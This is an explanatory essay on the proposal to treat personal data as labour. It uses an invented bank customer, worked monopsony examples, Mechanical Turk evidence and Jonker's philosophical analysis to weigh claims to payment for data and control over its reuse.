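# Treating Personal Data as Labour: The Proposal and What It Means for Data Rights and Reuse

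## What personal data are and who profits from them today

Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a bank record, a photograph with a name on it, or the route a phone took. Banks, shops, app makers and social networks collect such data while serving their customers and rarely pay for them. They use the data to sell advertising, judge borrowers and train artificial intelligence. In 2018 a group of economists and technologists proposed that generating data should count as work, and researchers have since debated whether the people behind the data deserve pay, control over later uses, or both.

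Ana is an invented bank customer in Germany who repays a loan on time every month. She drives to work with a map app open on her phone, and one evening she uploads a photo of a birthday party to a social network and tags two friends. The bank, the map company and the social network now all hold new records about her, and the social network also has new records about her friends, though Ana probably wouldn't say she had produced anything. She is a contributor, meaning a person whose activity generates data, intentionally or not.

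### Volunteered, observed and inferred data

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, classifies personal data by how much the person did to create them. In its *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data*, volunteered data are what people explicitly share about themselves or others, such as the tags Ana types. Observed data are records of behaviour that a firm captures while the person is doing something else, such as the location readings the map company collects from Ana's phone. Inferred data are conclusions that a firm computes from data it already holds, such as a credit score, and Ana usually knows little about how hers is worked out.

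Ana's friends see the tag as a friendly gesture, but to a software developer it makes the photo a labelled example, a picture with the right answer attached. Developers train an image-recognition model by giving a program many such examples, comparing its prediction with the label each time, and adjusting the program's internal numbers until it also predicts well on pictures outside the training set. The trained program is separate from the photos used to train it, so if the social network uses Ana's photo for this purpose and she deletes it a year later, the model still works as before.

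When Ana drives, her phone sends its position at short intervals, and the map company calculates speeds on each stretch of road from those positions. It pools them with readings from other phones, compares the result with the usual speed at that hour, and predicts how long the trip will take the next driver. Nobody can learn anything about Ana from the average speed on a busy street, but they can from her own trace. Deleting her name may not change that, because a trace that starts from the same house every morning can be linked to whoever lives there. More generally, the OECD says that data analysis has made it easier to link seemingly anonymous data to a person, which blurs the line between personal and non-personal data.

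Ana's loan involves all three kinds of data. She volunteered the data in her application form. The bank logs each instalment as it arrives, which fits the OECD's description of observed data, although the OECD also reproduces an older scheme that counts paid bills as data people provide, because payers know a record exists. Credit scores are inferred data. Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, collects data from more than 10,000 companies, including banks, phone providers, insurers and utilities, according to Logan in *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*. For its industry scores, SCHUFA sorts the stored records into types, such as past payment defaults and the number and duration of a person's credits, and assigns each person to a statistical group of people whose records looked similar in the past. SCHUFA calculates its new general score more simply, by adding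 up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999.

When Ana next wants to borrow, a bank weighs her score with other information, and a landlord may want to see the bureau's report before letting her a flat. This is reuse, which means any use of data after the first, or for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. The bank recorded her instalments to keep its books, but the landlord relies on a report that draws on them. The bureau also judges other borrowers against a history that includes Ana's record. The score is personal data because it relates to her, even though she never entered it anywhere.

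### Nonrival and excludable

Data from one car trip or one photo can serve many purposes because data are nonrival, meaning that many people can use them at once without using them up. Outsiders, however, often cannot get access to them. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) contrasts data with a kilogram of rice, which is gone once somebody has eaten it. Any number of firms can simultaneously train their software on the data from 10,000 cars driving 10,000 miles.

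A good is excludable when someone can deny others access to it. In 2012, outside developers' apps drew posts from Twitter through a technical channel that the company ran. Twitter limited each app to about 100,000 installations unless the developer got special permission. There were as many posts as before, but Twitter could restrict access to them because it controlled the channel. Jones and Tonetti see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where machine learning methods are public but each firm keeps its driving data private.

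The firm can keep others from using Ana's data much more easily than she can. She can stop using the map app, but the map company already has the location data it collected. Savona (2026), in *Data value and data governance*, writes that people who have shared their data cannot control further use, and that reusing the data costs next to nothing. European law gives Ana some recourse, including rights to see her data and to have them erased, but it does not clearly make anyone the owner. Firms hold most of her data. Duch-Brown, Martens and Mueller-Langer (2017), in *The economics of ownership, access and trade in digital data*, surveyed the rules and concluded that the law on data ownership was incompletely defined, in the European Union and elsewhere, so that in practice control fell to whoever held the data.

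### A by-product of doing something else

Ana repays because she owes money, drives because work is across town, and tags the photo because her friends will enjoy it. All three activities also produce data. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2021), in *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, start by assuming that data are a by-product of economic activity, so a firm that does more business also learns more. To collect traffic data on another thousand commutes, the map company has to get another thousand commuters to open the app, because it cannot order the data the way a carmaker orders steel.

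Some people do produce data on purpose, such as workers paid to draw boxes around faces in photographs. National accountants have a test that would include these workers but not Ana. United Nations guidance, which Savona quotes, treats an occupation as data-producing only if the worker carries out tasks that add to the data "in a proactive and calculated manner". But the test is for measuring how much firms invest in data, and it was never meant to settle who deserves a share of the proceeds.

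The fact that data are a by-product also helps to explain why so many apps are free. Each additional customer gives the firm a record that may be valuable later, as well as whatever price it charges. If the record is valuable enough, the firm benefits from cutting the price, even to zero, to attract more customers and collect more records. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, derive free apps from a model of this kind, and their 2021 version also accounts for new firms that run at a loss while they build up data. The explanation for free apps is theoretical. One would expect free apps if data are valuable to firms, but apps can be free for other reasons too, such as the near-zero cost of serving one more user.

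### Free services in exchange for data

Ana pays no money for the map app or the social network. In the Brookings commentary *Should we treat data as labor?*, computer scientist Jaron Lanier and economist Glen Weyl, both from the 2018 group, and their co-authors call the arrangement a "two-way in-kind transfer": users often get free services, and technology companies get the data. Savona (2019), in *The Value of Data*, calls it a barter and adds that people enter it willingly and see it as one. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, note that the market research company Nielsen pays consumers cash for access to their browsing and purchase data, but that most companies in this position, including Facebook and Google, compensate users through the quality of free services.

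Ana does get a map in exchange for her data, and she probably values it. But the exchange has no visible rate, since nobody tells her how much service she gets for each kilometre she drives, and she has no opportunity to negotiate. The service also ends when she stops using it, while the firm may go on using her data.

People also provide data in exchange for services they pay for. Ana pays interest on her loan, and the bank gets her repayment record as well. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti make the same point about Tesla's customers, who give the company both a large sum of money and exclusive rights to the data they provide while driving in exchange for a car.

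Firms earn from the data in several ways, and advertising is the most visible. A social network can sell a shoe company the chance to show an advert to people like Ana without handing over her profile, which it keeps for the next advertiser. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan class this as an indirect sale of information. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported $196.2 billion of advertising revenue for 2025, out of total revenue of $201.0 billion, and an average of 3.58 billion people used its apps each day that December. Advertisers are also paying for people's attention, and Meta spends heavily on software, data centres and staff, so the advertising figure is not the price of the data. But the data clearly matter to the business, and the risks Meta lists to its results include its dependence on "data signals" that it does not control.

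Data also improve the product. Each drive makes the map company's next forecast a little better, and better forecasts attract more drivers. Jones and Tonetti report some evidence on how this works from a study of Amazon. Weekly sales forecasts for a product improved as the company gathered more weeks of data on that product, but they did not improve much as the number of products in the category grew.

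AI training overlaps with product improvement, but a model trained on tagged photos can end up in products unrelated to the network where Ana posted hers. In October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, EU member states agreed on a position that would make AI training easier while keeping the definition of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

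Some firms sell or license the data outright. Data brokers gather records from companies, public agencies and websites, and supply them to clients that want to check identities, target their marketing or catch fraud. Credit bureaus are a much older version of the same business. Other firms prefer to keep their data to themselves. Jones and Tonetti expect firms to hoard data when selling them would help a competitor, and think society loses a good deal as a result.

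Because data are nonrival, a firm can put the same data to all of these uses. Data from Ana's drive can improve a forecast today, help select an advert this evening and train a model next year.

### Who is paid, who decides and who can move the data

Three questions recur throughout this subject: who is paid for the data, who decides on their reuse, and who can take them elsewhere. At present Ana receives services, or in the case of the loan only the loan itself, and the firms keep the revenue. The firm holding the data mostly decides on reuse, within the limits of privacy law. The GDPR gives people a right to portability, which lets them obtain their data in usable form and have them sent to another service. European regulators read this right as covering volunteered and observed data but not inferred data, so Ana could take her location history to a competing map app, but not the conclusions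 that the first one had drawn from it.

Payment for personal data and control over it don't always go together. A firm could pay Ana every month and still refuse to let her move her data or have any say over what the image-recognition model is for. A law could also let her veto every reuse of her data without requiring anyone to pay her.

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) proposes that society treat data, at least in part, as the labour of the people who generate them, instead of as capital that firms create by observing those people. Contributors would have a claim to payment, and competition, regulation and a labour movement for data would give them more bargaining power against the few dominant firms that now treat the data as free.

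## The argument for treating data as labour

Lanier had been criticising free online services for years before the 2018 proposal. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he wrote that people can live with the drawbacks of "free" information only while most of the economy is not about information. He expected that to change as sectors such as manufacturing, energy and health care became more automated.

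In an interview about the book with Knowledge at Wharton, Lanier gave the example of automatic translation. Companies have scraped the internet for translations that people had made, and their software recombines them statistically to provide a free service. The human translators earn nothing when somebody uses it. Lanier wanted a universal royalty scheme, in which each use of the service would pay a tiny sum to the people whose work went into it. He proposed setting the sums with a "what-if" calculation of how much less the service would be worth if one person's data had never existed. That difference is the marginal value of the person's data. He also wanted people to own what firms record about them, and the blog Andy Hinesight quotes his rule that each individual will be "the commercial owner of any data" measurable from that person's state or behaviour.

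Weyl, an economist, added that the market for data is missing. In 2018 he, Lanier and three co-authors set out the argument in a five-page paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* The same year, Weyl and Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, devoted a chapter to it in *Radical Markets*, which proposes new markets as a remedy for inequality and stagnation.

Proponents argue that people who contribute data add value to digital products. Treating their data as capital hides this, which lets a few large buyers hold the price down. If firms paid for data, people would supply better data, the gains from AI would spread more widely, and many people would have dignified work. But the dominant firms profit from free data, so they will pay only if someone has the power to make them.

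### What contributors add

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues attribute the failure of older AI systems to their reliance on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Machine learning instead uses examples of people doing a task. Some people supply these examples just by letting a firm use data from their shopping or travel. Others correct a machine translation while using it, label images for a few cents each, or post videos. Ana's drive to work is at the passive end of this range, and tagging her photos takes slightly more effort.

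It is hard to dispute that these products need people's data, but how much of their value comes from the data is less clear. The products also need computing power, programmers and entrepreneurs, and some of the profit comes from the advantages of a large network. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge all this, and add that firms have to track, record and organise behaviour before it becomes data. They say only that they doubt users' share would be negligible in a competitive market.

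The argument depends on how the value of extra data changes as more are collected. The thousandth speed reading from one street barely changes the average. But a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, can take on harder tasks as its data grow, and it can't start on some of them without a great many examples. If the harder tasks are also worth more, the value of extra data may fall slowly or even rise. Proponents point to the dominance of a few large firms in the data economy, but this is weak evidence, since large networks of users would produce the same pattern even if extra data were worth little. The Amazon forecasts that Jones and Tonetti report are mixed evidence, since extra weeks of data helped much more than extra products. Even if a bigger pool of data keeps getting more valuable, one person's part of it may be worth very little.

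Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues saw one way to avoid choosing between labour and capital, which was for AI to disappoint. It hasn't.

### The contrast with capital

Societies have changed their minds before about what counts as labour. Slavery, and to a lesser extent feudalism, treated farm work as the possession of a master or lord, and later reforms gave workers recognition and a claim to what they produced. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think data could make the same move. (Posner and Weyl also use the feudal comparison, and Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, counts them among the writers who use "techno-feudalism" as a label for the present.) The 2018 paper compares the two views on five points:

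| | Data as capital | Data as labour |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data | Companies | Individuals |
| Whose effort the rewards should encourage | Entrepreneurs' | Ordinary contributors' |
| The future of work | Universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone | Data work |
| Where self-esteem comes from | Life beyond work | "Digital dignity" |
| The social contract online | Free services for free data | Countervailing power that creates a market for data labour |

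People who see data as capital regard them as a kind of exhaust that consumers give off and firms collect. On the labour view, data belong to users and should mainly benefit them. People who see data as capital also expect AI to replace workers, and plan either to support those workers with a basic income or to reserve for humans the jobs that AI does badly. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues instead regard machine learning as another production technology that makes labour more productive and creates a new class of jobs.

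Proponents of treating data as labour attribute the present arrangement, in which users get free services but no payment for their data, partly to historical accident. Early internet companies had plenty of venture capital but little idea how to make money, and the free software movement had taught users to expect free services. Google and then Facebook found that they could earn money from advertising targeted with user data. Users got used to this exchange and didn't revise their expectations when the same data became useful for AI.

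The authors concede that the contrast is too simple, but in the Brookings commentary they argue that the word still matters, because people respect labour and workers respond to incentives. I think the historical analogy supports a weaker claim, because abolition and labour reform changed the law as well as attitudes, so they can't show what a new attitude would do by itself. A social network could call Ana a worker and still pay her nothing. The word would help her if it led users to demand payment or brought her a worker's legal protections, but those protections depend on whether driving with an app open is labour at all.

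### How a single buyer holds down the price

A monopsony is a market in which one buyer, or very few, can hold down the price paid to sellers. Suppose a unit of location data, say a thousand kilometres of driving, is worth 10 to a map company. Some drivers mind sharing their location more than others, so the company must offer a higher price to get more data. To get *q* units, it must pay *w* = *q*/10 for each.

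If several map companies compete for the data, none can pay less than 10, because a rival would offer drivers a little more. The price rises to 10 and drivers supply 100 units.

A company with no rivals does best by paying 5 per unit, which brings in 50 units. It spends 250 on data worth 500 and keeps 250. To get a 51st unit, it would have to pay everyone 5.10 per unit, including the drivers who were content with 5. Its bill would rise from 250 to 260.10, so the extra unit would cost 10.10 and bring in only 10. The bill for *q* units is *q*²/10, so each extra unit adds about *q*/5, which reaches 10 at 50 units.

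Under competition, drivers receive 500 in total above the least they would have accepted, and the companies make no profit. With a single buyer, the drivers gain 125 and the company 250, a total of 375. The missing 125 is the net value of the 50 units that drivers would have supplied for less than 10 but the company chose not to buy. The monopsony account therefore contains two complaints, that half of the drivers' gain goes to the company and that some useful data are never produced.

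### Why the price is zero

In this example a company that pays nothing gets no data, so monopsony explains a low price but not a price of zero. Ana receives no money, so her case needs a further explanation.

She may receive a wage in kind. Posner and Weyl write that monopsony may be holding the wages of data labourers at 0, "or more precisely", at the value of the services and entertainment that users get. On that view, the map is her wage, and the complaint is that it is too low.

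Another possibility is that people supply a lot of data without payment because they produce them while doing something else. Suppose drivers would hand over the first 100 units for nothing, since they have the app open anyway, and that further units cost the company more and more, as before. To get a 101st unit, the company would have to offer 0.10 per unit and pay it on all 101 units. That comes to 10.10 for a unit worth 10, so the most profitable price is zero. If only 60 units were free, the most profitable price would be 2. In either case, competing companies would bid the price up to 10, because each unit is worth 10 to them whatever it costs the driver to supply. Buyer power and free supply can therefore produce a price of zero together, though neither would be enough alone.

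Other explanations don't involve buyer power. One more driver's data may add almost nothing to the forecast, or the company may be able to learn the same things from her neighbours' phones. Recording and paying fractions of a cent also costs money. To the extent that these are the reasons, Ana would earn little even if ten map companies competed for her data.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put more weight on users' ignorance. They think few users know that their data are useful for AI, and that the largest firms have an incentive to keep them unaware, because users who knew would ask for payment. They call this an extreme version of monopsony. Their explanation is plausible, but users would also be likely to remain unaware if the sums at stake for each of them were too small to be worth finding out about.

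### The evidence from Mechanical Turk

For evidence of buyer power, the 2018 group relied mainly on a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where "requesters" post small tasks at a stated price and workers choose which to do. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, measured the elasticity of labour supply, which is how strongly workers respond to the pay a requester offers. VoxEU's *Monopsony in online labour markets* gives the example of an employer who cuts wages by 10% and loses 1% of the workforce, an elasticity of 0.1. In a highly competitive market the elasticity would be very high, since workers would leave for a slightly better offer.

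If the elasticity is *e*, a profit-maximising buyer pays a fraction *e*/(1 + *e*) of what the work is worth. The drivers in the first example have an elasticity of 1, so the company pays half. With an elasticity of 0.1, it would pay one eleventh, or about 0.91 for a unit worth 10.

Dube and colleagues estimated the elasticity in two ways. First, they collected records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and measured how quickly each batch disappeared from the site. Because well-paid tasks might also be harder or duller, they trained a program to predict pay and speed from the task's description and other features, then compared only the variation in pay and speed that the program did not predict. Better-paid batches disappeared slightly faster, which implies an elasticity of about 0.08.

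Dube, Jacobs and colleagues also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random, mostly to answer other questions. In three of them, the researchers first posted a generic task and asked who would like to hear about future work. They then split the volunteers into groups and offered each group the next task at a single price. One of these experiments offered 1,800 workers a task of judging whether an Amazon review was positive or negative. Of the 600 offered 3 cents, 357 accepted, compared with 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents, so a two-thirds rise in pay brought in only 14 more workers. The three experiments together gave an elasticity of 0.06, and the weighted average of all five was 0.14. The journal version (2020) kept the figure of around 0.1.

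The team calculated that workers receive less than 20% of the value they produce if requesters use their power fully. That share is surprisingly low for a site with many employers and easy searching. The team's preferred explanation is that workers have different tastes in tasks and can't easily compare them, for instance by sorting them by real hourly pay.

These people came to a website to earn money, which is not why Ana opened her map app. The study also found buyer power in a market with many buyers, while the argument about data is supposed to rest on there being few. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues infer that Facebook or Google should have even more power over its users, because a small requester on Mechanical Turk must face workers who are more responsive to pay than those facing a "siren server" (Lanier's name for the giant firms that gather data from a network and profit from it).

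One of their estimates came closer to Ana's situation. Microsoft gives people loyalty points for searching with Bing, and the group found that active members of the programme responded even less to the points than Mechanical Turk workers did to pay. But people search when they need to find something, so there is a limit to how much more they will search to earn points. Monopsony power depends on whether users would switch to a rival that treated them better, and a study of active members leaves out people who would have switched from Google for more points.

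This evidence also fits poorly with the complaint about missing data. If the drivers' elasticity were 0.1 at every price, and they still supplied 100 units at a price of 10, a single buyer would pay them 0.91 and get about 79 units. The economy would lose a fifth of the data, compared with half in the first example, but the drivers would do far worse. This calculation stretches the estimates well beyond the few cents over which the experimenters varied most of the pay. If people respond less to pay, the case for paying them has to rest more on fairness.

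### Whether pay would improve the data

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues care about the quality of data at least as much as the quantity. The people who know most about a task rarely have a reason to help a machine learn it. Firms either give the labelling to strangers with little context, on sites like Mechanical Turk, or coax it out of users for free. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' examples of the second approach are the language-learning app Duolingo and reCAPTCHA, the test that asks web visitors to prove they are human. Workplace data are scarcer still, because employers don't want to give AI companies their internal records for nothing. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggested that this might be why AI had done so little for productivity by 2018.

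That last suggestion now looks doubtful, because AI systems have since become able to do a good deal of skilled work without any general scheme to pay users for their data, though they might have improved faster with one. A market might also fail to pay the right people, since a firm that sold its internal records would keep the money unless its employees had some claim to it.

Most evidence on pay and quality comes from crowdwork, meaning small online tasks done for money, and it isn't encouraging. Kingsley, Gray and Suri report in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* that research on crowdwork had found that higher pay does not produce better work, contrary to what economic theory predicts. However, paying more for every task does not specifically reward good work, because careless workers get the raise too.

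The 2018 group was working at Microsoft on ways to estimate how much each data point improves a model's predictions and to base payment on that, so a wrong tag would earn nothing. They admitted that many conceptual and computational problems remained. Posner and Weyl would give part of the job to unions, which could vet their members and certify the quality of their data.

Even under a perfect scheme, the claim that payment improves data quality fits volunteered data much better than observed data. Ana could tag her photos more carefully or correct a wrong street name on the map if she were paid. Payment might also persuade her to leave the app on, and a generous enough payment might persuade someone else to leave a phone running in a taxi. But it wouldn't make either phone measure its position more accurately.

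Another worry is that paying people can make them less willing to do something, which economists call crowding out. Ana tags her friends because they will enjoy it. If the network offered her a cent per tag, she might start to see tagging as a badly paid job and stop, or tag photos indiscriminately. One of the experiments that Dube and colleagues reanalysed provides limited evidence on this. Researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to think of uses for a brick and offered them nothing, 5 cents or 25 cents. Of the 131 people offered nothing, 68 accepted, compared with 52 of 89 at 5 cents and 82 of 118 at 25 cents. So about half were willing to work for free, and small payments did not put people off. But they were all on the site to earn money, and the figures measure only whether they accepted the task, not how good their ideas were. Someone who tags photos for friends could well react differently,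 and that is the case that matters for most of what people do online.

### Income and dignified work

The argument for spreading the gains begins with how few people the big technology firms employ. In 2018 Facebook, Google and Microsoft were each worth about as much as Walmart or more, with between a tenth and a hundredth as many workers. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues estimated that the share of these firms' income going to wages was only a small fraction of the usual 60–70%, though they called their own attempts "primitive". If AI takes over more jobs and other firms come to resemble these, owners will get more of the income and workers less. Payment for data would return some of that income to workers. Citing forecasts that AI could automate up to half of all jobs, they thought data work might become a significant part of national income. Marketplace (2018), introducing an interview with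 Weyl, summarised the book's view more bluntly, saying that we are all already working as unpaid data labourers.

How widely payments would spread the gains depends on how firms calculate them. Lanier wants an economy in which incomes form a bell curve with a strong middle, instead of a few big winners and a long tail of people with almost nothing. But his what-if rule pays people according to the difference their data make, and those differences could be very unequal. A translator of a rare language might do well while Ana gets pennies. Lanier accepts that some people will always be at the bottom, and that if firms pay for information, users will have to pay for services. Ana's gain would then be whatever she has left after paying for the map.

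The claim about dignity rests on a different worry, that young people were spending more and more time on games and social media, which gave them none of the standing of a job because everyone regarded it as consumption. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues thought that recognising it as production could change that. They offered no evidence for this, and it seems likelier for some activities than others. A translator whose work trains a machine has a skill that others could recognise, and so perhaps does a person who makes popular videos. It is harder to see what dignity Ana would gain from a royalty for being tracked on her way to work. The group wrote in a Brookings commentary that "we now work all day, every day". They meant this as a case for payment, but it also describes something many people would rather escape.

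### Countervailing power

If the dominant firms benefit from free data, they have no reason to start paying. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "countervailing power" in 1952 for large institutions, such as unions, that can stand up to a dominant firm. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think this power could come from competition, unions and government, but that all three would have to work together.

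Lanier and Weyl argued that competition could come from large companies that were behind Facebook and Google in collecting data and might catch up by paying users for it. They doubted that a start-up could do this without a large partner. One such company was Microsoft, which employed them both, and they acknowledged that it might benefit if users came to see themselves as producers. This is a reason to look closely at the claim that rivals would bid up the price of data, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. A company has a reason to pay for data while it is catching up, but once it has caught up it has the same reason to stop as everyone else.

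A union could bargain for many users at once and threaten to withhold their data. As support, Posner and Weyl say that British wages hardly rose during early industrialisation, despite better technology, until unions arrived, and then wages and productivity both grew quickly. They admit that much else was happening at the time, and that unions also brought strikes and rigid rules.

A strong seller of data could lower wages under some conditions. *Data and Inequality* (2026) contains a model that compares a single seller of data with competing sellers. When firms can hardly replace workers with capital, wages are lower with a single seller, because it restricts access to the data and fewer informed firms compete for workers. When firms can replace workers very easily, wages are higher with a single seller, and in a range between these cases the number of sellers makes no difference to wages.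 The seller in the model is not a union, but if a data union became the only source of its members' data, the members might gain as contributors and lose as employees. Posner and Weyl hope that unions would instead share data among many companies and so weaken the largest ones.

Governments could change the rules. Labour law assumes that people know when they are at work, so it fits badly when they produce data while shopping or playing. The Brookings commentary raises the idea of a minimum data wage but notes the difficulty of applying it to "work" that people enjoy.

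### From payment to control over reuse

The 2018 proposal is mainly for a functioning market for data, and nearly every advantage it lists comes from paying people. It also deals with ownership. The first row of its table gives the data to individuals, and the text describes European privacy law as "increasingly shifting ownership rights in data to the users that generate them". That quotation overstates what the GDPR does, because the rights it gives people don't make them the owners of their data. The commentary asks for more rules of that kind.

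The 2018 paper treats ownership mainly as a way of getting paid. It notes that users can increasingly withdraw their data and move it to competitors, which would help them bargain. It does not address what happens after a sale, such as whether Ana could object if she sold a year of driving data to the map company and the company used it to train a model for an insurer.

Vallarino (2025), in *Data for Inclusion*, a study of credit records in Uruguay, credits the 2018 paper with the idea that people produce data through their economic behaviour and "should retain rights over its reuse". On this reading, consent and portability matter as much as payment. Later in the study, Vallarino describes the idea as people keeping ownership of their data and choosing to share them for compensation. The two versions can conflict, because owners can normally sell what they own and give up any further say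 over it.

Vallarino also has a different goal from Lanier. Lenders often can't see borrowers' good repayment records, and Vallarino thinks poor borrowers would pay less interest if more lenders could see them. Under his approach, Ana would decide which banks may look at her record of paying on time, and get a cheaper loan in return. On the 2018 view, she would instead have a claim to money from the firms that profit from the record. She might like both, but a payment wouldn't get her a cheaper loan if the next bank still couldn't see that she pays her debts.

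Other writers take positions between these two. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) summarises the data-as-labour school as wanting users to know more about which data firms collect, to have more control over how firms make money from the data, and to get more of the reward. Weyl himself has moved towards control. Gardels, in *Data As Labor*, describes a proposal by Weyl and Matt Prewitt for cooperatives that would bargain over both the price of data and the terms on which platforms use it. *Data Dignity*, from RadicalxChange, the organisation through which they promote these ideas, calls for people to decide together how companies may use their data and to negotiate compensation, because data are rarely about one person. Ana's photo shows her and two friends, and if everyone the data describe has a right over reuse, all three have that right.

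## Whether producing data is labour, capital or neither

Society could treat data as labour even if generating them were not really work, much as courts treat companies as persons for some purposes. Jonker's *Is Data Labor?* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2024) therefore compares data with two conceptions of labour. One is the everyday idea of work, which excludes most of what people do when they generate data. The other concerns workers' bargaining position, and Jonker thinks internet users are in a similar enough position to deserve similar protection.

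Jonker defends the comparison against the objection that data are things and labour is an activity, arguing that records come out of a continuing interaction that both the user and the platform shape. A map company decides how often phones report their position, as a factory owner decides the layout of an assembly line, but the result still depends on the driver's or assembler's activity. Records also do not simply copy reality. A high school in New York was once wrongly labelled "the saddest spot in Manhattan" because of the words in social media posts from that location. Which posts existed depended on who was allowed to post and what people thought proper to say, and the method used to locate posts could confuse the school with the homes next door.

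### The everyday idea of work

People usually contrast work with leisure and with idleness. They regard work as necessary, because most people have to earn a living and everyone needs what others produce, and leisure as something they could do without. The contrast with idleness is harder to state. Jonker's preferred answer is that labour takes effort, in the sense that a person could have done something else and would, at some level, have preferred to. Marx wrote that the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect first builds the structure in the mind, which suggests that purpose is the mark of labour. Jonker thinks that test would leave out too much, since artists' models and nightclub bouncers earn money partly for their looks or build, and much of what parents do for their children is unplanned.

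People who call an activity work are also making a claim about how others should respond to it. Jonker illustrates this with two players of the video game Call of Duty. Joti, an investment analyst, plays to unwind. When her spouse calls her to dinner with their children, she replies that she can't come because she is busy. "No you're not, you're playing video games!" her spouse says, and Joti has no good answer. Johan is practising the same manoeuvre, but he plays professionally. The same reply from his spouse would fail, because playing is his job, though his spouse could still complain that he shouldn't be working at dinner time.

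Johan's playing takes priority over other activities in a way that Joti's does not. An activity can have this priority without being worthwhile or enjoyable, since people give priority to jobs they hate. Work in the everyday sense also deserves pay and recognition, though plenty of it, such as caring for relatives, gets neither.

Jonker then imagines a professor who uses a search engine while researching a paper. The search is part of the professor's job, and it also gives the search company training data. Few people would say that the professor is working for the search company as well. Supplying the data takes no effort beyond the search, has no priority of its own, and adds negligible value to the company's software. The same is true of Ana's drive. If she arrived late, her boss might accept heavy traffic as an excuse, but not that she had been contributing speed readings.

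Tagging photos comes closer to work. Jonker's idea of effort covers a celebrity who gives up an evening of television for a paid appearance, so it may cover Ana's tags too. Her tags don't count as work mainly because they lack priority and don't seem to deserve pay, and both judgements depend on what people already recognise as work. Fifty years ago, for example, Johan's spouse might have found "I'm busy" as weak an excuse from him as from Joti.

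Jonker accepts that the everyday idea of labour is conservative. It explains why "data as labour" sounds odd to many people, but that doesn't refute the proposal. Jonker also accepts that some people who supply data are plainly working, such as those who rate a chatbot's answers for money. The dispute is about contributions that nobody yet treats as work.

### The position workers bargain from

Economists treat labour, like land and capital, as a factor of production, but the law gives workers protections that it doesn't give to sellers of land. The economic historian Karl Polanyi called labour a "fictitious commodity", because nobody produces human activity in order to sell it, and whoever buys it gains some control over a person. That control is one reason for laws on child labour and working hours.

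Jonker adds that workers typically have less bargaining power than employers. They need a steady income for rent and groceries, and few have enough wealth to live on or can risk starting a business. A firm can usually carry on when one worker leaves, while the worker loses an income and can't make the same goods as cheaply alone. Employers' authority is also open-ended, because no contract can list every task in advance and firms need room to adapt. A star engineer may avoid these problems, but labour law is designed for the typical worker.

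Jonker finds a parallel to each of these in the position of internet users. Nearly all of them expose data, because the services they use rely on targeted advertising. A platform loses almost nothing when one user leaves. Platforms also keep data for purposes they may not have thought of yet, under terms that let them reuse or share it. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, for example, profiled swing voters for the Trump campaign using Facebook data that researchers had collected for academic purposes.

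**Dependence** is the weakest of the parallels between workers and users. Workers are said to need their wages, but the claim about users is only that nearly all of them hand over data, which doesn't show that they need to. Ana couldn't pay her rent without her salary, but if she deleted the map app, she would open another one or follow the road signs.

Venkatesh, in *Surveillance Capitalism*, makes a better case that users depend on platforms. People need to take part in social life, and the more of their friends use a platform, the more they lose by staying away from it. When Facebook crashed for a few hours in 2014, some Americans called the emergency services. Teenagers in one experiment found 24 hours without social media close to torture. Many jobs and welfare benefits are also hard to apply for without a phone or computer. Venkatesh's grandmother has never used either and lives well,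 but she built her social life before these platforms existed. Venkatesh compares younger people to peasants who lost their land and came to need wages, which their grandparents had not needed.

The argument is persuasive for a dominant messaging service but much less so for a map. A miserable day without a phone is also poor evidence of a need comparable to food or housing. More importantly, a worker needs the money that the employer pays for the labour, whereas Ana needs the service, which the firm provides on condition that it can collect her data. If the social network found another source of income and stopped collecting data, her social life could go on unchanged, but her wages would stop if her employer no longer wanted her labour. That makes Ana more like a customer of a monopoly electricity company than an employee.

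Venkatesh anticipates part of this objection and replies that creating an account does not itself satisfy any social need. People create one as a means to an end, and in doing so they agree to let the firm record whatever they do afterwards. This shows that there is a trade, but it doesn't turn everything Ana does after signing up into work. Shoppers make a similar trade when they accept a supermarket's loyalty card, and that doesn't turn their shopping into work.

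The user may be worse placed than the worker in one respect, though. A worker who resigns can often find a similar job at similar pay, but someone who leaves the network that all her friends use can't find them all on another one.

The stronger threat fits users better. Jonker thinks it would persist even if many platforms competed, because no platform would need to fear losing any one user. The 2018 group instead blamed low pay for data on monopsony, a shortage of buyers. But a supplier can be small without being weak. A grain merchant would hardly notice if one wheat farmer stopped selling, yet the farmer still gets the market price because other merchants want the wheat.

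Jonker's point is stronger about the terms of use. No platform will rewrite its privacy policy for one customer, and competing platforms may offer similar policies if few customers choose between them based on privacy. Many workers also face standard contracts, but an employer who loses a worker at least has to find and train a replacement.

An employer and a map company both have open-ended authority, in different forms. The employer can tell a worker what to do all day, while the map company can only suggest a turn. However, the employer's authority ends when the worker resigns, while the map company may go on finding uses for Ana's old journeys after she has deleted the app. The parallel with employment supports a right over reuse more directly than it supports a wage.

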